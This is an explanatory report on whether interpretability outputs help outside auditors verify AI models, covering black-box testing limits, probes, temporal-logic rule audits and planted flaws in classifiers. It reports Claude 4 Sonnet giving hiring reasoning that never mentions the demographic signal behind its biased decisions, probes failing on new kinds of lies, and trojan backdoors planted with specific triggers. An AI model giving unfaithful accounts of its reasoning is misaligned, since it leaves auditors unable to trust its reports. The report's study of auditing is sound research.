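# Do interpretability outputs help outside auditors verify what an AI model does?

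## What an outside auditor has to establish, and what interpretability tools provide

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against a claim, a rule or a standard. Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain why a model produces the outputs it does. Its tools turn parts of a model's computation into something a person can read, such as a rule, a set of highlighted words, a diagram or a sentence in plain English. Auditors have good reason to use these tools, since nobody can follow a large model number by number, but the tools may not make auditors' verdicts more accurate.

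Suppose a developer says its chatbot does not treat users differently by nationality, and a regulator asks an outside auditor to check. The natural test is to write a few hundred requests, send each one twice with only the user's nationality changed, and compare the answers.

### Why test prompts do not settle the claim

When an auditor tests a model by sending it requests, the verdict depends on which requests the auditor writes. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones. Some requests asked for help gaining power or taking it from somebody, such as winning a promotion at a superior's expense. Control requests shifted nobody's power but tended to draw refusals for other reasons. When the nationalities of the user and the person affected were swapped, refusals of the power requests shifted in a consistent direction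 more often than chance would predict. The study detected no such bias in the control requests, so an auditor who had written only those would have passed the models. That pass would have been partly due to the test's design, because control requests involving China or its allies also drew more refusals, whether as the user's country or the affected person's, and the swap made the two effects cancel.

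Context matters as much as topic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested for racial and gender bias in hiring, using résumés that differed only in the candidate's name or other signals of identity. In a bare test with an instruction not to discriminate, the four open models they tested showed racial gaps under 2%. They then kept the instruction but added ordinary details, such as a company's name and culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates reached 12% across the models and settings they tried.

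An auditor also has to word the claim precisely before testing it. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of answers about international conflicts, stating the user's nationality moved 12% to 33% of answer pairs toward the user's country and 7% to 23% away from it. The net shift was small, and statistically significant for only one model. Whether these models "treat users differently" depends on whether the claim is about the average shift or about individual answers.

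Auditors also have to account for scale. If an auditor draws n prompts at random from real traffic and sees no failures, the highest failure rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n. By this bound, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand after 3,000 prompts without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, a billion queries would contain a million failures.

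Jones and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even when it has not done so yet, and extrapolate from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which the auditor of the nationality claim cannot take for granted. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that, without extra assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system whose workings the auditor cannot see.

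### Who audits, and with what access

An outside auditor checks claims about a model and is independent of its developer. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, include journalists, lawyers, regulators and civil society groups among such auditors. Independence matters because a company checking its own product has a stake in the result. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a check by the product team an "evaluation" or "assurance".

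With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read or change the model's internals. Grey-box access is in between. For example, a developer might reveal the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, partly because it shows how the system really behaves. For some claims, black-box access may be nearly enough. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied what those networks could see. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large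 auditing network, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The fairness gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, so those outputs contain most of what an auditor needs to estimate it.

In that experiment, however, the developer was honest, and the queries came from the same distribution on which the researchers measured the true gap. In another task, a hypothetical developer reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. An auditing network that saw only the final yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it had. Access to the model's internals helped a good deal.

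### Three auditing jobs

An auditor may want to predict what a model will do with a new input. For example, after seeing some of a chatbot's answers, perhaps with explanations, the auditor predicts whether it will help a Nigerian nurse who asks about a tax fine. The score is the share of predictions that are correct.

Finding an unknown flaw is a different task, because nobody has told the auditor what to look for. The auditor succeeds by finding one real problem and documenting it properly, so a tool that produces ten leads can be valuable even if nine are worthless, provided the auditor has time to check them all.

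*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming or refuting a stated claim, and evaluation as any measurement or analysis of a system's properties. One reproducible counterexample can refute the claim that a chatbot never treats nationalities differently, but confirming that claim is much harder. An auditor who finds no unequal treatment has learned something only if the same search usually succeeds on models that do have the flaw. Verifying a claim therefore means establishing, with a known error rate, whether it is true.

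An explanation that works for one of these jobs may not work for another. For example, it might help people guess a chatbot's typical answers but be useless for the rare request on which the chatbot discriminates.

### What the tools produce

Most of the tools start from activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. It uses these lists to compute the next layer's activations. A single number in an activation seldom means anything a person could name, but the whole list carries information about the text.

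Suppose a chatbot refuses the request "I'm a nurse from Lagos. How do I appeal a tax fine?" but answers when the nurse is from Boston. Each kind of output below might be relevant to this difference.

- A rule is a condition with a result, such as "if the request names a foreign city and mentions tax, the model refuses". It is easy to apply to new cases. It may also fail on them, if it fits only the examples behind it.
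- A feature attribution is a score for each part of the input that shows how much that part contributed to the output: "Lagos" 0.6, "tax" 0.3, "nurse" 0. On an image, the scores form a saliency map, with the influential regions lit up.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that breaks activations into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. People or other models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. "Lagos" might switch on a feature with the label "Nigerian places". The label is a guess and can be wrong.
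- A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect one property from activations. After training on requests from Nigerian and American users, it might tell the two groups apart even where a request names no country.
- An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on the way to one output, for example "Lagos" to "Nigeria" to "foreign tax law" to a refusal.
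- A text explanation is an account in ordinary language, such as "the request concerns foreign law, so the model declines". It may come from the chatbot itself, when the auditor asks for its reasons, or from a separate model that reads the activations.

An auditor with only black-box access can fit a rule to the model's inputs and outputs or ask the chatbot for its reasons. The auditor can also estimate attributions by deleting words and seeing how the output changes, though Casper and colleagues warn that such estimates are frequently misleading. SAEs, probes and attribution graphs need access to the model's activations.

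Finding information in a model's activations does not by itself show what the model does with it. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internals whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence against pandering. This test works less well for discrimination by nationality. A useful chatbot has to keep track of where a user lives to answer questions about tax or visas, so a probe will probably find nationality in its internals whether or not it discriminates.

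Changing the activation tests more directly whether a model uses the information. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about White candidates and over texts about Black candidates, and took the rescaled difference between the averages as a direction, u. During each hiring decision they replaced every activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u, so that every candidate had the same neutral value in that direction. They did the same for gender. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every setting they tested, usually below 1%, even though the directions came from a simple synthetic dataset and the test used real résumés. This is fair evidence that the models had been using the information. In some models, the edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

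Probes can also be much less accurate on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on lies that four language models told when instructed to. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on. They averaged 0.67 on new kinds, and for one kind they did about as well as guessing on two of the models. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 figure would greatly overestimate how well the probes detect lies that arise in other ways.

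### How to measure whether an explanation helps

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the practical value of an explanation as the score people reach with it minus their baseline, the score they reach without it. Without a baseline, a study in which auditors get 80% of cases right may only show that the cases were easy.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a model. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have had little to do with which words were highlighted. Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of studies of AI-assisted decisions,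 in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Those studies concern users of AI advice, and auditors may do better, but that would need to be demonstrated.

Scoring a verdict also requires knowing the right answer. Usually nobody knows it for a model in public use, so experimenters plant flaws. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as an auditor of medical prediction models, some with a planted flaw and some clean, using queries alone. The experimenters checked beforehand that flawed and clean models returned answers in the same form, so that the format would not reveal the flaw. They also kept every query and looked for attempts to look inside the tool. Because the auditor was an AI system, the design can reveal little about how well people would do. But any such test needs clean models, because false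 alarms cannot be counted without them.

False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Take 100 models, of which 5 are flawed, and a tool that catches 80% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. On average it gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 flawed models | 4 | 1 |
| 95 sound models | 9.5 | 85.5 |

Only 4 of the 13.5 flags, about 30%, point to a real flaw. A flag is still a useful lead, since it raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 30%, but an auditor who treated every flag as proof would be wrong more often than right. Overall accuracy doesn't show how useful the tool is, because the tool classifies 89.5 of the 100 models correctly and one that never flagged anything would classify 95 correctly. If 50 of the 100 models were flawed, the same tool would produce 40 correct flags and 5 false ones, so 89% of its flags would be right. Experiments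 in which half the models have planted flaws can therefore make a tool look much more reliable than it would be in practice.

Asking auditors whether an explanation helped them is no substitute for any of this. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 people predict the outputs of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. People who found the program more predictable tended to predict it better, but explanations changed how predictable it felt without changing how often people's predictions were right. Adding randomness to the program made predictions worse but did not make the program feel less predictable. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to visual explanations raised people's ratings of their understanding and trust. Auditors would be worse off if explanations raised their trust without improving their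 accuracy.

People also infer more from explanations than the explanations support. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews research in which users overinterpreted saliency maps or generalized from an explanation of one output to the whole model. An auditor who checks a general claim using a few explained examples could make the same mistake.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. It is convincing if a reader finds it plausible, which depends on the reader as much as on the model. A complete list of a model's activations would be perfectly faithful but almost useless. A fluent paragraph of reasons can convince readers even when it doesn't match what the model computes.

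Karvonen and Marks found a clear case of the second kind. They asked models to write out their reasoning before each hiring decision. In conditions where the decisions were biased, they found no mention of race or gender in that reasoning. In one setting Claude 4 Sonnet, a model that reasons at length before it answers, favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points. The researchers picked out 63 résumés on which its decision flipped when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning on these never acknowledged the signal. They could tell that the reasoning left something out because they had run both versions of each résumé. An auditor with only the written reasons would have seen sensible remarks about the candidates' qualifications.

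## Checking a robot's plan from logical rules

Some robots plan their movements from a set of logical rules. The planning software produces only plans that satisfy the rules, so the rules are faithful by construction. An auditor with access to the rules must still work out what the robot could do while following them.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two main sources of such rules. People can write them, either directly or in ordinary language that software translates into logic, or software can learn them from examples of good and bad behaviour. Researchers often call the resulting rules interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about rules in temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. Three cited social science to support it. None had tested it on people other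 than their own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran such a test.

### A worked rule

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). Linear temporal logic (LTL) deals with statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at home". Signal temporal logic (STL), which Siu and colleagues used, extends LTL to measured quantities such as distance, and gives each operator a time window. Two operators are enough for this example:

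- F₀₋₃₀ x ("finally") is true at a given moment if x is true at least once from that moment to 30 steps later.
- G₀₋₃₀ x ("globally") is true if x is true at every moment in that window.

Suppose a robot has 30 steps to reach a flag and bring it home without touching an enemy. An engineer might write this loose rule:

F₀₋₃₀ flag ∧ F₀₋₃₀ home ∧ G₀₋₃₀ ¬enemy

In English, it means "eventually at the flag, eventually at home, never touching an enemy". But a robot that starts at home satisfies "eventually at home" at step 0, before it has moved. It can then walk to the flag and stay there until time runs out. It has followed the rule and lost the game, because nothing in the rule puts the flag before the return home. Nesting one "finally" inside the other fixes this:

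F₀₋₁₅ (flag ∧ F₀₋₁₅ home) ∧ G₀₋₃₀ ¬enemy

The inner window now starts when the robot is at the flag, so the robot has to be home within 15 steps of that moment. The lengths of the windows also matter, because if both "finally" windows were 30 steps long, the robot could reach the flag at step 30 and come home at step 60, long after the game had ended.

The table compares the two rules on three plans. In each plan, the robot starts at home and avoids every enemy.

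| Plan | Loose rule | Nested rule | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the flag at step 10, stays there | Satisfied | Broken | Lost |
| At the flag at step 10, home at step 20 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Won |
| At the flag at step 18, home at step 28 | Satisfied | Broken | Won |

A rule is valid if every plan that satisfies it wins, even if some plans that break it also win. The nested rule can therefore still be valid, although the plan in the last row breaks it and wins. Validity also depends on the map. If the flag is 20 steps from home, no plan can satisfy the nested rule.

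Rules for ordinary software can have the same flaw as the loose rule. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), which concerns program specifications written by language models, gives an example of one that accepts the intended output in every positive test case but also permits the output −1 when a valid answer exists. Someone who checked the specification only against correct outputs would miss the problem.

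### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults from a pool of volunteers and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Participants learned the game and the notation, and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60. Each case had a starting grid map and a set of rules for the blue team, which had to reach a flag and return it home while avoiding any stationary red players.

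Participants chose one of three answers:

- The rules are valid, so blue always wins.
- The rules are invalid because no plan can satisfy them.
- The rules are invalid because they permit a plan in which blue loses.

They saw the rules in three formats. One was the raw formula. The second replaced the symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested ones. The third was a decision tree, a branching diagram with a condition at each fork. The rules contained only 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

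On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time without reading the rules would have scored about 50%, which is better than the average participant did. Participants didn't know that half were valid, though, so they had no particular reason to answer this way.

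Participants preferred the English text, but no format produced significantly better answers, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty. The length and nesting of the rules had no significant effect either, though they varied only within a narrow range.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But the 13 who rated themselves most familiar were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Education was a significant predictor in the main statistical model, but a follow-up correlation between education and score was not significant, so the evidence that education helped is weak.

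Participants were right more often than not when the rules were valid. They tended to approve rules that permitted a loss as well, so they were wrong about those more often than not, and the effect was large. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to approve an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop once they find it. With the loose rule above, people can easily picture a robot that fetches the flag and walks home. That plan satisfies the rule and wins, so the rule looks fine. Wrongly approving a rule is a dangerous mistake for an auditor because it lets faulty systems pass.

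Siu and colleagues do not apply the 45% figure to real robots. Their participants were new to the task and did not know how often such rules are sound. They earned money for correct answers but faced no penalty for missing a dangerous rule, whereas a working auditor might. In other ways the task was easier than a real audit, because the enemies stood still and everyone agreed on what counted as winning.

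### Making people show their work

In *STL*, a NeurIPS follow-up, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results with active learning, in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. In a simpler game, Blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten pairs of rules and maps as valid or invalid. The rules were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols.

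A control group only read the rules. Other participants also had to draw paths for the robot that satisfied the rules, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". For some of these participants, software checked each path and rejected it if it broke the rules.

| Group | People | Accuracy (mean ± SD) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules only | 17 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
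| Drew paths, no feedback | 18 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 16 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The accuracy and time figures exclude eight people who gave up. Four more participants thought aloud while they worked, and the researchers analysed them separately.

All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing paths took about twice as long without a clear gain in accuracy. It also did not make people's confidence a significantly better guide to whether they were right. The groups were small, and by a rough calculation the five-point gap between the control and feedback groups has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so a moderate benefit is still possible. About a third of the verdicts were wrong in every group. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%, because the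 game, the rules and the number of possible answers all changed.

The paths people drew help explain their errors. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. But when the rules were invalid, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied the rules. They had found wins but missed a loss that would have refuted the rules. One participant approached the task as an auditor should, by imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the rules would stop it.

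Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the approval bias did not reappear. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment, so the bias remains a plausible finding from one study of this task, with some support from related work.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for the awkward cases and show them to people. STL suits this because it can measure how close a run came to breaking a rule. If a robot must always stay more than 1 metre from people, the run's score is the robot's smallest distance from anyone, in metres, minus 1. A score of 0.1 means the robot obeyed the rule but came as close as 1.1 metres to somebody. *SPECOLA* (2026) presents a tool that scores simulated robot runs this way. Researchers often run hundreds of simulations and can't watch them all, so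 the scores help them choose which ones to view. This is a good way to find suspicious behaviour, but it does not prove that a robot will always behave well, because the worst case may not be among the simulations.

### How people misread the logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied what people get wrong in linear temporal logic (LTL). The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

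The researchers ran four rounds of surveys over two years. The first round, with 90 students in an applied logic course, supplied questions for the later rounds. Participants then translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
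| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For example, a person who wants "whenever a door is open, the robot is still" might write "open → still", which constrains only the first moment. The correct formula, G(open → still), applies at every moment. Readers also had trouble with "until". In LTL, "x until y" guarantees that y eventually happens, but half of the 2021 students thought, in at least one translation, that x could continue forever.

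These results are better than those from the capture-the-flag game, but the task was easier, because translating a formula only requires understanding it, while validating it also requires considering every plan it permits. Greenman and colleagues also asked whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, as well as signs that some participants found mismatches harder to recognize than matches.

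Mistakes in writing rules affect auditors too. If a developer leaves out "always", the robot can follow the rule exactly and still do something nobody wanted. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot planner, LIMP, that translates spoken-style instructions into LTL and plans from the result. LIMP guarantees only that its plan satisfies the translated rule, so somebody still has to check whether the translation expresses the user's intent.

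AI systems can do part of that inspection. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) had a language model translate a formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, so the requirement couldn't influence the translation. Their method's recall, averaged over the possible verdicts, was 8 to 10 points higher in each of four formal languages than that of a single model call given both the specification and the requirement. This result is about AI judges and doesn't show that human auditors would improve by the same amount.

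### A price formula in full view

Most people find a simple price formula much easier to read than temporal logic. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, with help from a model. Within each experiment, participants who had a model saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula behind the predictions, which used either two features of the apartment or eight. The two-feature version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant.

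In the experiments that asked people to guess the model's output, those who saw the two-feature formula did best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula. Seeing a formula can therefore help people predict the output if the formula is short.

The researchers then tested whether people would notice a large error. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. There was no such difference in the third experiment, where participants had written down their own estimates before seeing the model, which may have made them look at the apartment more carefully.

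The fourth experiment tested that idea. Without a warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the error less. When a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference essentially disappeared. The researchers think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The harm seems to depend on how the formula is presented, which an audit team can control.

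These participants were pricing apartments, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. Seeing its formula made them less likely to notice one. The researchers, however, had used the formula much as an auditor would. They saw how much weight it gave to bathrooms and designed apartments that would make the model fail, which they note would have been harder with a black box.

In a later experiment, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people predicted demand for bicycles with help from a model. Their average error was 108.8 with a transparent model and 115.9 with a black box, a difference that could be due to chance given how much individual scores varied. The study did not test whether people noticed unusually large errors, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2018 finding.

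### Where short rules help

Short rules can help people predict a model's answers. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) notes that researchers often cite simple decision trees as models a person can work through by hand. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim tested whether such trees help people predict the answers of small neural networks that classified wines and mushrooms. Each tree approximated a network and had at most three levels of questions. Guessing would have scored 50%. People scored 63.9% on both tasks without the tree, and 78.7% for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine with it.

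This is a substantial benefit, although the lower scores, from trials where the tree was hidden, are not a pure baseline because the same participants had already seen the tree on other trials. The 340 participants had also passed a comprehension test that another 300 people failed, so the results describe people who could already read the display.

The trees helped less when people had to change one attribute of a case so that the network would give a different answer. For wine, people with trees succeeded on 26.8% of attempts, compared with 43.6% for people who saw a list of numerical weights. For mushrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also review earlier comparisons of rules and weights, and find that the better format depends on the data and the task.

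Good software can make temporal logic usable by beginners. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used an interface called ASQ-IT to ask formal questions about an agent's behaviour. Their success rates at interpreting and writing queries were significantly above the study's threshold on every question, though some had difficulty with particular parts of the syntax. An auditor could use such a tool to investigate a suspicion, but describing a behaviour to look for is a narrower task than deciding whether every permitted behaviour is safe.

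### When the rules are only a copy

The robot in the MIT game had to obey its rules, but the wine and mushroom networks did not contain the decision trees that people used to predict them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose cases so that the tree and the network agreed on 90% of them, but their answers often changed at different points. A person could therefore follow the tree correctly, change an attribute just enough to cross the tree's threshold, and find that the network's answer stayed the same.

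Small inaccuracies in an explanation can matter to readers as well. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated classifier's decisions about curves on a graph. The researchers highlighted the parts of each curve that were supposed to matter and varied how much of the highlighted area was correct. When all of it was correct, people predicted 69% of decisions correctly. At 85% correct they scored 62.5%, a drop that may be due to chance, and at 70% they scored 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern behind the decisions. Some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern, so a good prediction score does not show that an auditor knows the pattern.

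Large language models contain no rule set that a developer could hand over. An auditor could ask for rules that imitate the model, but an accurate set may be too long to read. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the simple example of a classifier that separates points on either side of the line y = x. A decision tree that compares one coordinate at a time with fixed thresholds has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase of small steps. A person would learn no more from the resulting long list of rules than from the weights of a neural network.

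Shorter rules leave out more of the model's behaviour. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrongful refusals to help Nigerian users, and a set of rules reproduces all its other answers. The rules match the chatbot 99% of the time but omit the discrimination, so an auditor could read every rule correctly and still approve the chatbot.

A copy that agrees with the model on 95% of inputs says nothing about what the model does on the other 5%. In general,

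P(model fails) ≤ P(copy fails) + P(copy and model disagree)

if all three probabilities refer to the same mix of inputs. So even if an auditor proves that the copy never fails, the model could still fail on up to 5% of inputs. By the 3/n estimate for random testing, 60 randomly chosen prompts without a failure support roughly the same limit, at 95% confidence. The auditor would probably need more than 60 prompts just to measure the 95% agreement, and could check the model's own answers to those prompts directly.

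## Finding planted flaws in image classifiers

An image classifier is a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "wallet" or "red fox". Most modern classifiers are neural networks and, like large language models, have no written rules for an auditor to read. To test whether interpretability tools help people check a classifier, researchers can plant a flaw in it and count how many people find the flaw with each tool.

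### Two invented animals

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* whether explanations help people find a model's biases better than looking at its inputs and outputs does. They suspected that people usually find biases by looking at inputs and outputs, as when ordinary users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white people over people of colour.

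The researchers wrote a program, Two4Two, that draws two invented animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs slides along the spine, mostly inwards for a Peeky and outwards for a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peekies have leg positions up to 0.52 and Stretchies have positions from 0.48 upwards. Between 0.48 and 0.52 both animals are equally likely, so a model can gain by using other clues. The researchers planted two:

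- Colour: in the overlap, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. This link faded away outside the overlap, so colour helped with exactly the pictures that the legs could not settle.
- Block shape: animals with clearly inward legs had mostly cubic blocks, and animals with clearly outward legs had mostly rounded ones. Near the overlap, shape was random, so it gave the model no information that the legs did not.

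Background colour and posture varied independently of the class.

A model may not use every bias in its training pictures, so the researchers used the program to redraw pictures with one attribute changed and measured the effect on the model's output. Changing the legs flipped its answer 41.7% of the time, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the shape 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6% of answers, close to the figure for shape, but the flips had no consistent direction. Changes in colour explained 75% of the variation in how the model's score moved, changes in shape 31%, and changes in the background less than 1%. The right answer was therefore that the model used legs, colour and shape, but not background or posture.

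### What each group saw

The main study had 240 participants, who watched tutorial videos and passed comprehension questions. The researchers excluded 48 of them because their written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding. Each participant saw one of three displays.

One group saw a grid of 50 example pictures in five columns, sorted by the model's output from "very certain" Peeky, through "unsure", to "very certain" Stretchy. An auditor could build this grid using only pictures and the model's scores.

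Another group saw counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to change its answer. The model turned a picture x into a list of numbers z = φ(x) and computed the score w·z + b, whose sign decided the class. Adding αw to z changes the score by α(w·w). The network was invertible, so the researchers could compute x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw), the picture with the new score. Each row of the display showed one animal gradually changing in this way.

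The last group saw concept-based explanations. Software broke the activations in a middle layer into ten recurring patterns, and the researchers kept the five that correlated most with the output, though still weakly (0.21 to 0.34). For each of these patterns, participants saw example pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. Guessing would score 50%.

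| Attribute | Relevant? | Plain examples | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The small gap between counterfactuals and plain examples could easily be due to chance. The concepts group did much worse than guessing. About four in five of its members thought the background mattered, and two thirds thought the animal's colour did not.

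Their written answers help explain why. Many expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. An animal's colour, shape and posture all occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting that part cannot show which of them matters. Sixt and colleagues had predicted this problem and designed the animals partly to expose it. Concept-based explanations might therefore do better on flaws that appear in a separate part of the picture. But features often overlap in real pictures too, as race and gender do in a face.

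Counterfactual images seemed to help people judge whether colour and legs mattered, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons. The images also misled some people about the background. When the network changed the animal, it also changed the background, by about a tenth as much as it changed the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who noticed, 12 concluded that the background mattered. The images were faithful in that each one corresponded to the score the researchers had chosen, but people had to decide for themselves how large a change had to be to count.

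### Why plain examples were hard to beat

Plain examples let an auditor check quite directly whether an attribute matters. An auditor who wonders about the background can look along a grid of them, see red and blue backgrounds in every column, and rule it out. The grid shows every attribute next to the model's output, so the auditor doesn't have to work out what a highlight means.

In a pilot study for *Two4Two* (2021) with 30 people, fewer than half found each of two planted biases using plain examples. In the main study, people using the grid had most trouble with colour, which affected the classifier's output only in borderline cases. Many participants expected every picture to fit a hypothesis, so they could conclude from a single blue Stretchy that colour was irrelevant. Those who thought in terms of tendencies did better.

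The grid could also lead people to think the model uses an attribute that it ignores, and this experiment could not test for that. Block shape varied with leg position, so even if the model had ignored shape, one end of the grid would have shown mostly cubes and the other mostly rounded blocks. People would probably still have said that the model used shape, and they would have been wrong. The model in this study used every attribute that varied with the class, so the 93% score for shape does not show that people can tell an attribute the model uses from one that is merely correlated with it. To tell them apart, an auditor has to change one attribute at a time, as the researchers did to establish the right answers.

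People who correctly identify a flaw may still misjudge whether the model should be used. In the researchers' pilot studies, participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Triggers that no test picture contains

Participants in the Two4Two study could see the biased attributes in the pictures. Other flaws stay hidden until something unusual appears. A trojan, or backdoor, is a flaw that somebody trains into a model so that a particular trigger causes a particular wrong output. Researchers have since planted hidden flaws in language models too, but Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, worked with ResNet50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They planted 12 trojans with triggers that most people would recognize:

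- Four used a patch, a small image pasted into the picture. A smiley emoji made the model answer "bullfrog".
- Four used a style, which changed the look of the whole picture. A piggy bank in the style of jellybeans became a "ruler".
- Four used a natural feature, an ordinary object in the scene. A fork could make the model answer "cicada".

The researchers altered about one training picture in 3,000 for each patch or style, and changed the label on about one in 1,500 for each natural feature. The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test pictures, the styles on 82% to 100%, and the natural features on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would give little sign of the flaws.

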